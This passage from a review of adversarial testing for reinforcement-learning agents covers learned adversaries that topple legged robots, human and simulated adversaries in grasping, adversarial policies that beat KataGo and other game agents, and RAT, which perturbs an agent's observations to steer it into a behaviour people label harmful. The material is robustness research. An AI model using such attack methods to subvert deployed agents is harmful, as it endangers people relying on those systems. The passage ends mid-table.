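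In a separate simulation, Shi and colleagues compared a learned adversary with their four standard push tests. The standard tests caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the adversary made the robot fall every time. This adversary could only push the robot, not change its commands, but it had the joint readings and could alter its push at every control step.

Random pushes can easily miss a rare sequence that makes the robot fail every time. This evidence doesn't support ranking the standard tests against the volunteers, because the volunteers could also change the robot's commands.

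Stronger pushes might not have made the standard tests more revealing. Weng and colleagues tested three controllers on Digit, a humanoid robot, by striking it with their compressed-air ram while it walked in place. The best controller withstood an impact of 26.4 kilogram-metres per second, about the average effective momentum of a straight punch by an Olympic boxer. Harder impacts did not always lead to worse outcomes. Weng and colleagues attribute this to the controller's feedback, since the robot reacts to each blow and may react better to a hard one.

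They also chose not to fix the point in the robot's stride at which the ram struck, arguing that a fair test has to accept such variation. A learned adversary can instead wait until a leg is in the air, push, and push again while the robot is still recovering. A routine that changes its push every two seconds is unlikely to match that timing by chance.

### A controller that had proved itself in the field

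Shi and colleagues then attacked a much more capable controller on the ANYmal. The CERBERUS team had used it in a mission of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition that the team won. Its designers had trained it for places such as caves and snowy mountains, and it rarely failed in the real world. The controller receives 208 measurements of ground height and has a memory of earlier observations.

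The adversary could change the commands, falsify the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3 degrees, and apply small forces to the feet. On the real robot, it used only the commands and the orientation errors, because the simulated forces could not be reproduced accurately. The commands stayed within 0.5 metres per second and 0.5 radians per second, as in the volunteer challenge.

This combination toppled the simulated robot on flat ground. The same attack made the real robot lose its balance, but an early stop kept it from falling completely and damaging itself. When Shi and colleagues scaled the orientation errors down to at most 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in both simulation and reality. This agreement matters because a learned adversary can exploit errors in a simulator's physics, and such a failure would not be evidence about the real robot.

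Shi and colleagues also trained separate adversaries for each combination of the three channels:

| What the adversary could change | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|
| Commands only | No |
| Orientation estimate only | No |
| Forces on the feet only | No |
| Any two of these | Yes |
| All three | Yes |

Most push tests vary one thing at a time, so they miss failures that need two causes. A tester using this method could easily have concluded that the controller was safe within these limits. A successful single-channel attack may still exist, since training can fail to find one.

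People would also find these combinations hard to apply by hand. A joystick is a natural way to give a robot awkward commands, but it is much less obvious how to invent a series of orientation errors, each smaller than 3 degrees, that makes those commands dangerous.

Shi and colleagues used their field experience to choose the three channels and the limits within which the algorithm searched. They left out errors in the joint sensors because modern sensors are very accurate. On flat ground indoors, motion-capture cameras showed orientation errors close to the 3-degree limit, and earlier research had found larger errors on slippery or uneven ground.

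The attack worked when orientation errors were limited to 3 degrees and failed when they were limited to 2, so a team that had chosen 2 degrees would have reported a robust controller. The limits also apply to each disturbance separately. An orientation error of 3 degrees and a sudden command to turn are both plausible, but the robot fell because many such disturbances arrived in a particular order. Shi and colleagues call the risk of such failures in use "non-negligible" but did not measure it.

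Other simulated attacks exposed further weaknesses. Near stairs, the adversary first turned the robot towards the edge and then used the drop to topple it, whereas on flat ground it attacked at once. By changing the weights in the adversary's objective, Shi and colleagues also made it find cases where the robot's trunk hit one of its own front legs and cases where a knee motor exceeded its torque limit. Each training run tended to settle on a single strategy, so testers have to deliberately encourage variety.

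Controllers that don't use neural networks can have the same weakness. Shi and colleagues also toppled a simulated Unitree A1, another four-legged robot, whose controller predicts the effect of its movements from equations of motion. They used false orientation readings and awkward commands within the same limits.

### Repairing the controllers

Shi and colleagues repaired the field-proven controller by continuing its training with a 5% chance that it would face an adversary instead of ordinary random disturbances. This time the adversary could use all three channels. A newly trained adversary then failed to topple the repaired controller, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The repair had little effect on ordinary walking, as the robot's average error in following its commanded speed changed by less than 0.01 metres per second on each of four kinds of terrain.

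A failed attack alone is weak evidence that the repair worked, but tests on the real robot add some support. The repaired controller withstood the computed attack while an operator also pushed the robot. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the robot quickly lost its balance with the original controller but recovered with the repaired one. These demonstrations came without a count of successes and failures, but they tested the repair with disturbances that the adversary had not generated.

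Fine-tuning against an adversary may fix only the weakness that the adversary used. Shi and colleagues showed this with a version of the simple policy whose training included random pushes from the front and back but none from the sides. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. Fine-tuning fixed that, but a second adversary then toppled the robot by pushing it to the right. The robot resisted pushes to both sides only after a second round of fine-tuning. A person who watched the first fall would probably have tried the other side next, without needing to train a second adversary.

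Domain randomization helped less than fine-tuning against a learned adversary. Shi and colleagues trained a policy with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. A learned adversary could still topple the robot with pushes inside the same limit, although it needed more force than against a policy trained without random pushes. Fine-tuning against the adversary raised the necessary force further. The smallest force an adversary needs to topple the robot can therefore serve as a rough measure of robustness, if the adversary is strong.

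### People and a simulated adversary pulling at a robot's grip

In the grasping experiment by Duan and colleagues, people and a simulated adversary pulled objects from a simulated gripper while the robot was still learning, so the results are only indirect evidence about testing a finished agent.

The robot looked at an object from above and chose where to grip it and at what angle. It received a reward of 0 if it failed to pick up the object, 1 if it held on while the adversary pulled, and something in between if the adversary pulled the object away. Duan and colleagues set the strength of the pull so that it would dislodge a poor grip but not a good one. Each of the 25 participants practised ten times and then trained the robot on one object for about ten minutes. A program later tested each robot with 50 grips, followed by pulls in random directions.

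The table shows how often the robots kept hold of the object, as a percentage. The figures for human adversaries are averages over the five people who worked with each object.

| Object | Human adversary | Simulated adversary | No adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 40 | 38 | 4 |
| T-shape | 47 | 54 | 34 |
| Half-nut | 36 | 38 | 36 |
| Round nut | 46 | 50 | 40 |
| Stick | 67 | 54 | 18 |
| Average | 47.2 | 46.8 | 26.4 |

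Training against people was significantly better than training without an adversary. The averages for training against people and against the simulated adversary differed by less than half a percentage point, which was not significant. The benefit of an adversary varied greatly between objects. It was large for the bottle and the stick, because a robot can easily pick them up with a poor grip and so has little incentive to learn a better one. It was negligible for the half-nut, because even a robot trained without an adversary soon found the curved part that gives a secure hold.

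People helped most with the stick because some grips on it fail only when the pull runs along its length, and a person can see this by looking at the stick. Whenever the simulated adversary pulled such a grip in another direction, the robot received a full reward for a bad grip. With the bottle, a pull in almost any direction would dislodge a poor grip, so people's knowledge of shapes was no advantage.

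This also suggests why people did so much worse in the contest with the walking robot. Breaking a grip took a single pull in one of six directions, and the right direction was often visible. Toppling the ANYmal took a series of pushes and commands that had to fit the robot's movements. Intuition about shapes and forces helps more with the first task than the second. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation.

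Human testers may also stop attacking. Duan and colleagues noticed that one participant's pulls on the stick became more varied over time, even though the new directions never worked. The participant explained that some disturbances had seemed challenging for the robot and added, "after some time I didn't apply that perturbation again". Although the instructions were to make the robot fail as often as possible, this person had started to help it. A learned adversary can similarly fail to make a robot fall if its objective is wrong, like the attacker that made the ANYmal walk badly without ever toppling it.

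Duan and colleagues also ran a harder trial in which any of the five objects could appear in any position. One of the researchers acted as the human adversary for 200 training attempts. The robot trained against the human kept hold of the object in 34% of tests with random pulls, compared with 22% for a robot trained against the simulated adversary. Without pulls, it picked up the object in 52% of tests, compared with 28% for the other robot.

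The difference is too large to be explained by chance in the 200 test grips. But the trial involved only one person, who knew the system well, and only one robot of each kind, and results in the main experiment had varied widely between people. The trial still fits the idea that human knowledge helps most when training is short and the task is varied, since the simulated adversary then has to learn about five objects from very few attempts.

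### Later experiments with adversaries and people

So far, research on humanoid robots has used learned adversaries more than human ones. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, attacked policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Their adversary disturbs the robot's observations, its actions and the strength of its motors. At every step it decides whether to attack, and each attack incurs a fixed penalty, so it learns to save its attacks for moments when the robot is vulnerable. In one simulated run, it held off while the robot was on flat ground and attacked when the robot was about to climb some stairs.

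In simulation, policies trained with domain randomization succeeded in 94.4% of runs with random disturbances and in none with the adversary, although both kinds of disturbance had the same limits. Even policies trained without any disturbances succeeded in 77.3% of runs with random ones. The standard tests on the ANYmal showed the same pattern.

Zhang and colleagues then trained policies against the adversary and tested one on a real G1, with 20 trials on each of five surfaces, including slopes, stairs and gravel. No people attacked the robot in these experiments. The policy trained with domain randomization completed 64 of the 100 trials, and the one trained against the adversary completed 90. On stairs, the success rate rose from 45% to 85%. Training against computed disturbances therefore also reduced ordinary failures, whereas the Atari agents in Korkmaz's experiments became less tolerant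 of natural changes. A likely reason is that this adversary altered things that vary on a real robot, such as motor strength, instead of adding noise to pixels.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, trained two controllers for a four-legged robot against simulated adversaries that could tug with up to 50 newtons. A person then tugged the real robot from different angles. The controller trained with their new method kept the robot upright, while the other, a baseline, failed under weaker tugs. A person can't repeat exactly the same tugs for both controllers, but the difference in force doesn't explain the baseline's failure, because the baseline faced the smaller forces.

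*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used both human and learned opponents, though not under equal conditions. Four-legged Unitree Go2 robots play a game in which an attacker tries to reach a line before time runs out and a defender tries to stop it. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Wu and colleagues compared five training methods. In their own method, a separate program called a safety filter corrects any action that it predicts could lead to one of these failures. They trained the filter against a worst-case adversary, using the method from *MAGICS*, and kept it on while the robot learned to play.

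In simulation, the robots played against robots trained by the other methods. In the laboratory, a real robot trained by each method played against a person for ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender.

| Training method | Wins in simulation | Wins against a person, attacking | Wins against a person, defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | 77.5% | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Episode ends at a violation | 68.1% | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
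| Adjustable penalty | 63.0% | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Fixed penalty | 51.4% | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Limit on expected violations | 22.3% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The safety filter ranked first and the limit on violations ranked last against both kinds of opponent. The robot trained with an adjustable penalty won most of its simulated games but only three of 20 against the person. The person may have found a weakness that the simulated opponents had missed. The move from simulation to a real robot could also have caused the drop, and this method's results in simulation varied widely between training runs. With only ten rounds in each role, small differences mean little, since seven wins out of ten are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

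The person also adapted to each robot. Their peak speed averaged 2.14 metres per second against the attacking robot with the safety filter, compared with 0.74 against the robot with the adjustable penalty. An opponent who tries only as hard as necessary is realistic, but win counts are then an incomplete measure. The robot with the safety filter faced much faster play than the others, so its 14 wins out of 20 probably understate its lead.

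## Human opponents and trained opponents in games

The person who played against the Go2 robots could influence them only by moving around the field. An adversarial policy has the same restriction, so games allow a closer comparison between people and algorithms. The fullest evidence comes from the board game Go, where an algorithm found a weakness that years of public play had not exposed in one of the strongest programs. A person then learned to exploit it without a computer's help.

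### Opponents that win by confusing the agent

The goalkeeper that defended penalties without standing up comes from *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019). The researchers attacked simulated robots that others had trained by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. Each robot had trained for at least 680 million time steps. The adversary was rewarded for winning and penalised for losing or drawing, so nothing in its training specifically encouraged strange behaviour. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

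The clearest results come from the game You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker, trained by self-play, won 47% of games. An adversarial blocker collapsed into a contorted position and won 86% of games, because the runner fell over without any contact.

Hiding the adversary's position from its opponent removed most of the adversary's advantage.

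| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot observe the blocker | 78% | About 1% |

The sight of the adversary made the runner fall, although every observation was accurate. Filtering out false sensor readings would therefore be no defence.

The adversary must have found particular poses that made the runner fail, rather than winning just by being unusual, because blockers that lay limp or moved at random each won less than 1% of games. The evidence is weaker in the penalty shootout, where limp and random goalkeepers won as many as 30% to 50% of games.

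The rules also affected what the adversary could do. In a sumo game between humanoids, a player that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One opponent fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two others, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did. The adversary did much worse in a sumo game between four-legged robots, which Gleave and colleagues attribute to its having fewer joint positions to confuse its opponent with (15 instead of 24). But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so this comparison does not isolate the cause.

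Fine-tuning the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against a normal blocker. Training against both opponents reduced this problem. A newly trained adversary then beat each fine-tuned runner at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original. The new adversaries won differently, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, so fine-tuning may have removed the runner's confusion and left an ordinary physical weakness.

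### Why self-play does not guarantee a robust agent

In theory, self-play should protect an agent from opponents like these. Some idealised forms of self-play lead to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability. Practical training only approximates these methods and may stop far from an equilibrium.

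A trained opponent can reveal such a gap by setting a lower bound on exploitability. If two perfect players would each win half their games, an opponent that beats the agent 97% of the time shows that the agent's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. The true figure could be higher, since a better opponent may exist.

An opponent may win often against an agent because it plays better overall or because it has found a specific weakness. Researchers distinguish the two by looking for a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, in which the adversary beats the agent, the agent beats ordinary players, and ordinary players beat the adversary. Such a cycle shows that the adversary wins through a strategic blind spot rather than general skill, meaning a kind of situation that the agent misjudges and that an opponent can bring about through legal play.

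### Training an opponent for KataGo

The robots in these experiments were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this possibility on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. A connected group of stones is captured when it has no liberties, which are empty points next to the group. Players try to surround territory, and the game ends when both pass.

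KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, it uses the network to search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined. Without search, the version that Wang and colleagues attacked played like a weak professional. They estimate that it became superhuman at around 128 visits.

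The adversary could place stones and pass like any other player. During training and play, it could also run KataGo's network on any position, but it could not read the weights. Its training had four main features:

- It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, since imitating KataGo would have taught it ordinary Go.
- When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A normal program assumes that its opponent will choose moves as it does itself.
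- It started with random weights and first faced early, weak versions of KataGo. It moved on to a stronger version once its win rate passed a threshold, at first 50%.
- It also learned to predict details such as which player would control each point, so it could learn something from games it lost.

### The passing trick and its repair

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It secured one corner and scattered stones in areas that KataGo appeared to control. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

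The trick depends on how the game is scored. Before counting territory, people usually agree to remove stones that cannot avoid capture. The rules used here, which KataGo had also trained with, leave every uncaptured stone on the board, so KataGo could not score the areas containing the scattered stones unless it captured them before passing.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it predicted a win by an average of 134.5 points, when it was one move from losing by about 86. That estimate was badly wrong under KataGo's own rules, even if a person might call the result a dispute over scoring.

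A little search mostly prevented the mistake. The adversary's win rate fell to about 15% when KataGo used eight visits. Simulating KataGo's search as well as its network raised the adversary's win rate to 88%, but it fell to 8% when KataGo used 16 visits.

Wang and colleagues repaired the flaw with a hand-written rule that lets KataGo pass only when every legal move is inside its own completely safe territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. However, the rule created another weakness. In some positions, the first player to move in an area loses stones there, so passing is best. The repaired KataGo could not pass in such positions, and another trained adversary learned to set them up.

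### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues next trained an adversary against the repaired KataGo, this time increasing KataGo's search during training. The adversary found a different weakness, which also worked against the original program. The attack has three stages:

1. The adversary builds a small group and lures KataGo into surrounding it, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring.
2. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside.
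3. It fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures the whole group, which usually decides the game.

KataGo could often save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it does not detect the danger. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of a losing game, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the ring is captured.

The table shows results against the original KataGo. The adversary used only 600 visits per move.

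| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the 72% figure is about 58% to 84%. The overall decline is clear, though, so search offers some protection.

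Search often fails because KataGo's fatal mistake comes several moves before the capture. The adversary seems to have learned to lengthen this delay. In a sample of its wins, the last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture when KataGo used less search and 8.4 moves before when it used more. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits to find a saving move in five lost positions from games played at a million visits, and it failed in all five.

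David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggests that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone around the ring and cannot detect when that information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the ring as safe. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by one stone, which either completed or broke the ring. A few parts of the network responded very differently to the two positions, which is consistent with a weakness specific to rings but does not confirm Wu's explanation.

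### The cost of finding the weakness

Training the passing adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The cyclic adversary took 2,223 days, or 14%. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later raised the estimate of the computation used to train KataGo, which reduces the cyclic adversary's share to about 10%.

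Much of that computation went into making the attack work against deeper search. An earlier version of the adversary used about a third of the computation and already beat the repaired KataGo in 65% of games at 4,096 visits.

The adversary played about a million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. One person playing hour-long games for eight hours a day would need more than 300 years to play a million. But a community of players could reach that total, so the number of games alone doesn't explain why people had missed the weakness.

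### What people had found before

KataGo appeared in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis. The program and its weights were public, so players could experiment against it as often as they liked. Yet as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the passing trick or the cyclic attack before their work.

However, most KataGo users were probably not looking for bizarre ways to win. They generally consult it to learn good moves, and closed rings are very uncommon in normal play. The fact that people did not find the weakness is therefore evidence that ordinary use rarely exposes it, but weaker evidence that determined human testers would have missed it.

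People did know about other weaknesses in Go programs. Wang and colleagues compiled a list, largely from discussions with Wu:

- **Ladders.** In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and the outcome depends on stones far away. Beginners learn this early, but many programs misjudge it. KataGo has a separate routine that works out ladders for the network.
- **Counting liberties.** Programs sometimes fail to notice that a large group is about to be captured, even when an intermediate player would see it. KataGo's network receives the number of liberties as an input.
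- **Complicated openings.** Some opening sequences require unusual moves to avoid falling behind. KataGo's training includes a large collection of these variations.
- **Mirror Go.** A player copies the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board. This occasionally beats a program that never happens to find a good move that breaks the symmetry.

Most of these weaknesses involve patterns that Go players had already named, so a person could describe the failure and suggest a repair. Ordinary Go teaching does not cover the ring in the same way, and Wang and colleagues discovered the weakness only after their adversary had learned to exploit it.

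Knowing the weaknesses of earlier programs can still be a very efficient way to beat a new one. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program without the special opening positions and had it play two games against the professional Ryan Li. In the first, Li played an opening called the Flying Dagger, which had also troubled early versions of KataGo. The program misplayed it and never recovered. Li agreed to avoid the opening in the second game, and the program won.

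People can also build difficult positions by hand. One such position helped inspire the KataGo attacks. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Black can always win simply by connecting two of its groups whenever White moves between them. When KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the time. The position reveals a weakness in how KataGo reads the board, but it gives opponents no way to exploit that weakness because it would not arise in a real game.

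Wang and colleagues also programmed four simple attacks, which played random moves near the edge, filled the board in a spiral, played random moves anywhere, or used Mirror Go. The edge attack won 45% of its games as White against the original KataGo playing without search. None of the attacks worked well against KataGo with at least four visits, or against the repaired version even without search.

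These failures show that the cyclic attack is more sophisticated than playing oddly. They are weaker evidence about human testers, because the programs could not respond to KataGo's moves as a person would. The trained adversary also inspired the programs' designs, so the designs were not an independent sample of human ideas.

### How a person learned the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who worked on the study, learned the cyclic attack from records of the adversary's games. He then used it without help from a computer to win 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on KGS, an online Go server. The program was a version of KataGo run by someone outside the research team.

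In separate games, Pelrine gave the program three, five and nine extra stones at the start and still won. A human professional with a nine-stone advantage would practically never lose. General skill therefore can't explain these wins, and they are strong evidence that the program has a blind spot. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several top programs.

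The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning eight of 132 games against Leela Zero and five of 142 against ELF OpenGo. It still predicted moves as though its opponent were KataGo, so its predictions were often wrong. Pelrine, by contrast, had learned the general idea behind the weakness the algorithm discovered and could adapt it to his opponent.

People could also beat the adversaries easily. A novice among the researchers won against both the passing and cyclic adversaries. The cyclic adversary played over 2,300 games on KGS and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice level. It might have done slightly better if it had predicted human moves instead of KataGo's. Even so, the results are not transitive, because the adversary beat KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

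This cycle also explains why a normal rating system would not reveal the problem. A player who loses to beginners gets a low rating, which implies that it is very unlikely to beat a champion, so a developer who selected test opponents by rating would never have chosen the adversary.

### Defences and renewed attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using cyclic positions to start about 0.08% of its training games. Wu selected the positions by hand from the adversary's games and added contrasting examples, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties.

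By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of games against the newest KataGo playing without search, and none when KataGo used a moderate amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 processor-days, and its win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo at 4,096 visits, with a slightly different cyclic attack. The defence had made KataGo harder to beat, but KataGo still could not handle rings in general.

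Tseng and colleagues tested whether stronger defences would work. They first attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained for longer and on more examples of cyclic positions. They then tried two defences of their own.

In one defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training, each time training KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and this might explain why it misjudges large rings.

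The table shows how new cyclic adversaries performed against each program. The cost column gives each adversary's total training as a percentage of its target's training.

| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's training cost | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
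| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The compute used to attack the vision transformer looks high because the program had little training and the adversary started from an earlier adversary that had beaten KataGo. The extra training for the attack took 409 processor-days, less than the 563 used to train the program.

After nine rounds, KataGo nearly always beat the earlier adversaries if it could search a little. But a new adversary that was not used in those rounds, trained with about 5% of the compute used to train the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence had made some difference. Testing only against the earlier adversaries would have made the program look far safer than it was.

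The transformer result rules out the convolutional network as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely explanation, since an agent that always faces an equally strong opponent that chooses moves the same way may never explore certain positions. They did not test this directly, and a much deeper transformer might still behave differently.

The new adversaries also found one attack that did not use a ring, called the gift attack. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group that KataGo had evaluated as dead survives. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits but was much less effective with more search.

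Pelrine tried to reproduce the new attacks by hand, with mixed results:

- The gift attack worked when KataGo had no search. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.
- One new cyclic attack required more than 20 attempts to win at 512 visits.
- Another, which used a larger ring, worked on the third attempt at 4,096 visits.
- The attack on the vision transformer was the easiest, even though the program used 65,536 visits.

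The gift attack may be difficult for people because KataGo must search the area enough to consider offering the stones, but not enough to find what follows. The adversary can run KataGo's network to estimate where it will search, while a person has to guess. The larger ring requires a plan that people can understand rather than precise control, which probably explains why Pelrine could use it.

In all the cyclic attacks, an amateur could have saved KataGo by capturing the adversary's inner group in time. Tseng and colleagues base a test of robustness on this. An agent fails if it makes a losing mistake that a person of ordinary ability would consistently avoid in the same position. None of the defended programs passed. The test doesn't require an agent to be unbeatable, since losing to a stronger player would not count against it.

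In the nine-round defence, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a search method that uses less computation. Instead of training an opponent, it looks for situations that an agent handles badly. It uses quality-diversity search, which keeps a varied collection of promising cases instead of only the best one. Such a method could supply more varied examples, but a difficult situation is a strategic weakness only if an opponent can bring it about.

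### Human opponents in other games

In 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, a system that controlled a team of five characters in the video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games. OpenAI Five lost 42 of those games, to 29 teams.

At least 13 of the 42 losses were therefore to teams that had already won. A single win might be luck, but repeated wins suggest either great skill or a method that keeps working. The totals don't show which. They also don't show how exploitable the system was, because the 99.4% win rate is an average over everyone who played and would be the same if a trick that always worked had caused all 42 losses.

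Expert players can instead face the agent repeatedly with the explicit aim of exploiting it, as in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020). Diplomacy is a seven-player board game, and in the no-press version players cannot exchange messages. Seven equal players would each expect a seventh of the total score, or 14.3%, so a human who scores higher has an advantage over the agents.

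| Agent | Expert human score |
|---|---|
| DipNet, an earlier agent | 39.1% |
| Blueprint agent, without search | 22.5% |
| SearchBot, which adds search to the blueprint | 5.7% |

Expert play exploited DipNet heavily and the blueprint agent moderately, but scored well below an equal share against SearchBot. Search seems to have helped more in Diplomacy than against the cyclic attack in Go. However, the KataGo results show why a failed human attack is weak evidence that no effective attack exists. The Diplomacy study also trained automated exploiters, but the automated and human tests used different agents, so the results can't show whether people or algorithms were better at finding weaknesses.

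People and trained exploiters both succeeded against agents in the fighting game Street Fighter. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes tests of agents trained with five methods for two competing players. For each method, the researchers froze the highest-rated agents and trained new opponents against them. These exploiters won between 88% and 100% of games on average, depending on the method and the side of the screen.

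People also beat the agents "rather consistently" with simple tactics, such as staying in a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment. The agents sometimes responded sensibly, for example by defending when a person attacked. Ding doesn't report how many people played or how many games they played, so the human result can't be compared precisely with the exploiters' win rates. Still, finding a weakness did not require millions of training games.

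Relative to people, these agents were much weaker than KataGo. The game's built-in computer opponents could defeat most of the agents in the final comparison. A person may therefore have won partly through ordinary skill, so the success of a simple tactic here doesn't suggest that equally simple tactics would beat a superhuman agent.

*VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark based on competitive Pokémon battles, reports more mixed results. Trained exploiters won about 100% of their games. The agent beat an intermediate human player 5–0 and won two of five games against an advanced one. It did worse as strong players adapted to it.

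Five games are too few to estimate a win rate precisely. Five wins in five are compatible with a true win rate as low as 48%, and two wins in five are compatible with anything from about 5% to 85%. But if the developers had tested only the intermediate player, they would have seen no sign of the weakness that the exploiters found. The change over repeated games also matters because a frozen agent keeps the same weaknesses while its opponent learns.

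### What open play can show

Open play is useful because it exposes an agent to many people with different habits. A human win is also realistic in that it shows an ordinary player can cause the failure. Anyone who reliably beats the agent, whatever their skill, therefore sets a lower bound on its exploitability.

A human opponent's skill helps developers work out what to repair when the agent loses. A strong player may win by making slightly better decisions throughout the game, which suggests that the agent needs to play better generally. A weaker player who wins by repeating one unusual tactic has more likely found a blind spot. Developers can check by having the same player face other opponents of similar strength, by teaching the tactic to weaker players, or by giving the agent a large advantage, as Pelrine did.

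The people who choose to take part also affect the results. Enthusiasts may prefer to play well rather than search for tricks, and the strongest players may not take part. Players who have found a trick may keep using it, while those who lose several times may give up. The agent's failure rate per game then depends on how long each group keeps playing, even if the agent doesn't change.

Suppose 1,000 people each play an agent once, and one of them discovers a tactic that always wins. The agent loses 0.1% of these games. If that player uses the tactic in another 99 games, the overall loss rate rises to about 9%. If the player publishes the tactic and everyone copies it, the rate could approach 100%. Reporting results by player and in chronological order would show these changes much more clearly than a single average.

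## Methods that combine human judgement with automated search

People can contribute before or after an automated search. An algorithm discovered the cyclic attack on KataGo, and a person then learned to use it against other programs. Shi and colleagues drew on field experience before the search to set the limits for the adversary that made the walking robot fall. In more recent methods, people make other decisions, such as which behaviour would be harmful or how much of the task an attack must leave possible. In some, a language model designs the tests instead of a person.

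### People choose the harmful behaviour

*RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that collects coins near a bomb. Leading the robot away from the coins lowers its return, but a tester may care far more about whether an attacker could steer it into the bomb. RAT suits behaviour that a person can recognise but would struggle to put into a formula, unlike the falls that Shi and colleagues could write a formula to reward.

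The method has four parts, which all keep improving as training goes on:

1. The program shows a person two clips of behaviour, each 50 steps long. The person marks the clip that is closer to the behaviour the attack should cause, or calls it a tie.
2. A neural network called a reward model learns from these labels to score behaviour.
3. A second agent, the intention policy, learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to earn high scores from the reward model. It controls the robot directly, so it can learn the harmful behaviour without having to work through the agent under test.
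4. The attacker learns to alter the observations of the agent under test so that its actions match those of the intention policy.

The reward model gives each step a score, and the total for a clip determines how likely a person is to prefer it:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A and R_B are the totals for the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, the model predicts that a person will choose clip A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels.

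In the main experiments, the attacker could change each number in the observation by at most 0.1. It is trained to reduce the difference between the deceived agent's action probabilities and those of the intention policy, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training passes a gradient back through the agent's network, so it requires white-box access, but it doesn't require knowledge of the reward the agent was trained on.

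Early in training, the deceived agent rarely does anything like the harmful behaviour, so the attacker would get few useful examples. RAT therefore lets the deceived agent act until a random moment in each practice episode and then hands control to the intention policy. Another network gives more weight to the states that matter most for the attack.

Bai and colleagues tested RAT on a simulated robot arm that had learned eight tasks, such as opening a drawer or closing a window. In one set of tests, the attacker tried to make the arm work far from its intended target. In the other, it tried to make the arm do the opposite of its task, such as closing a window instead of opening it. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the eight tasks.

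| Attack | Wrong place | Opposite task |
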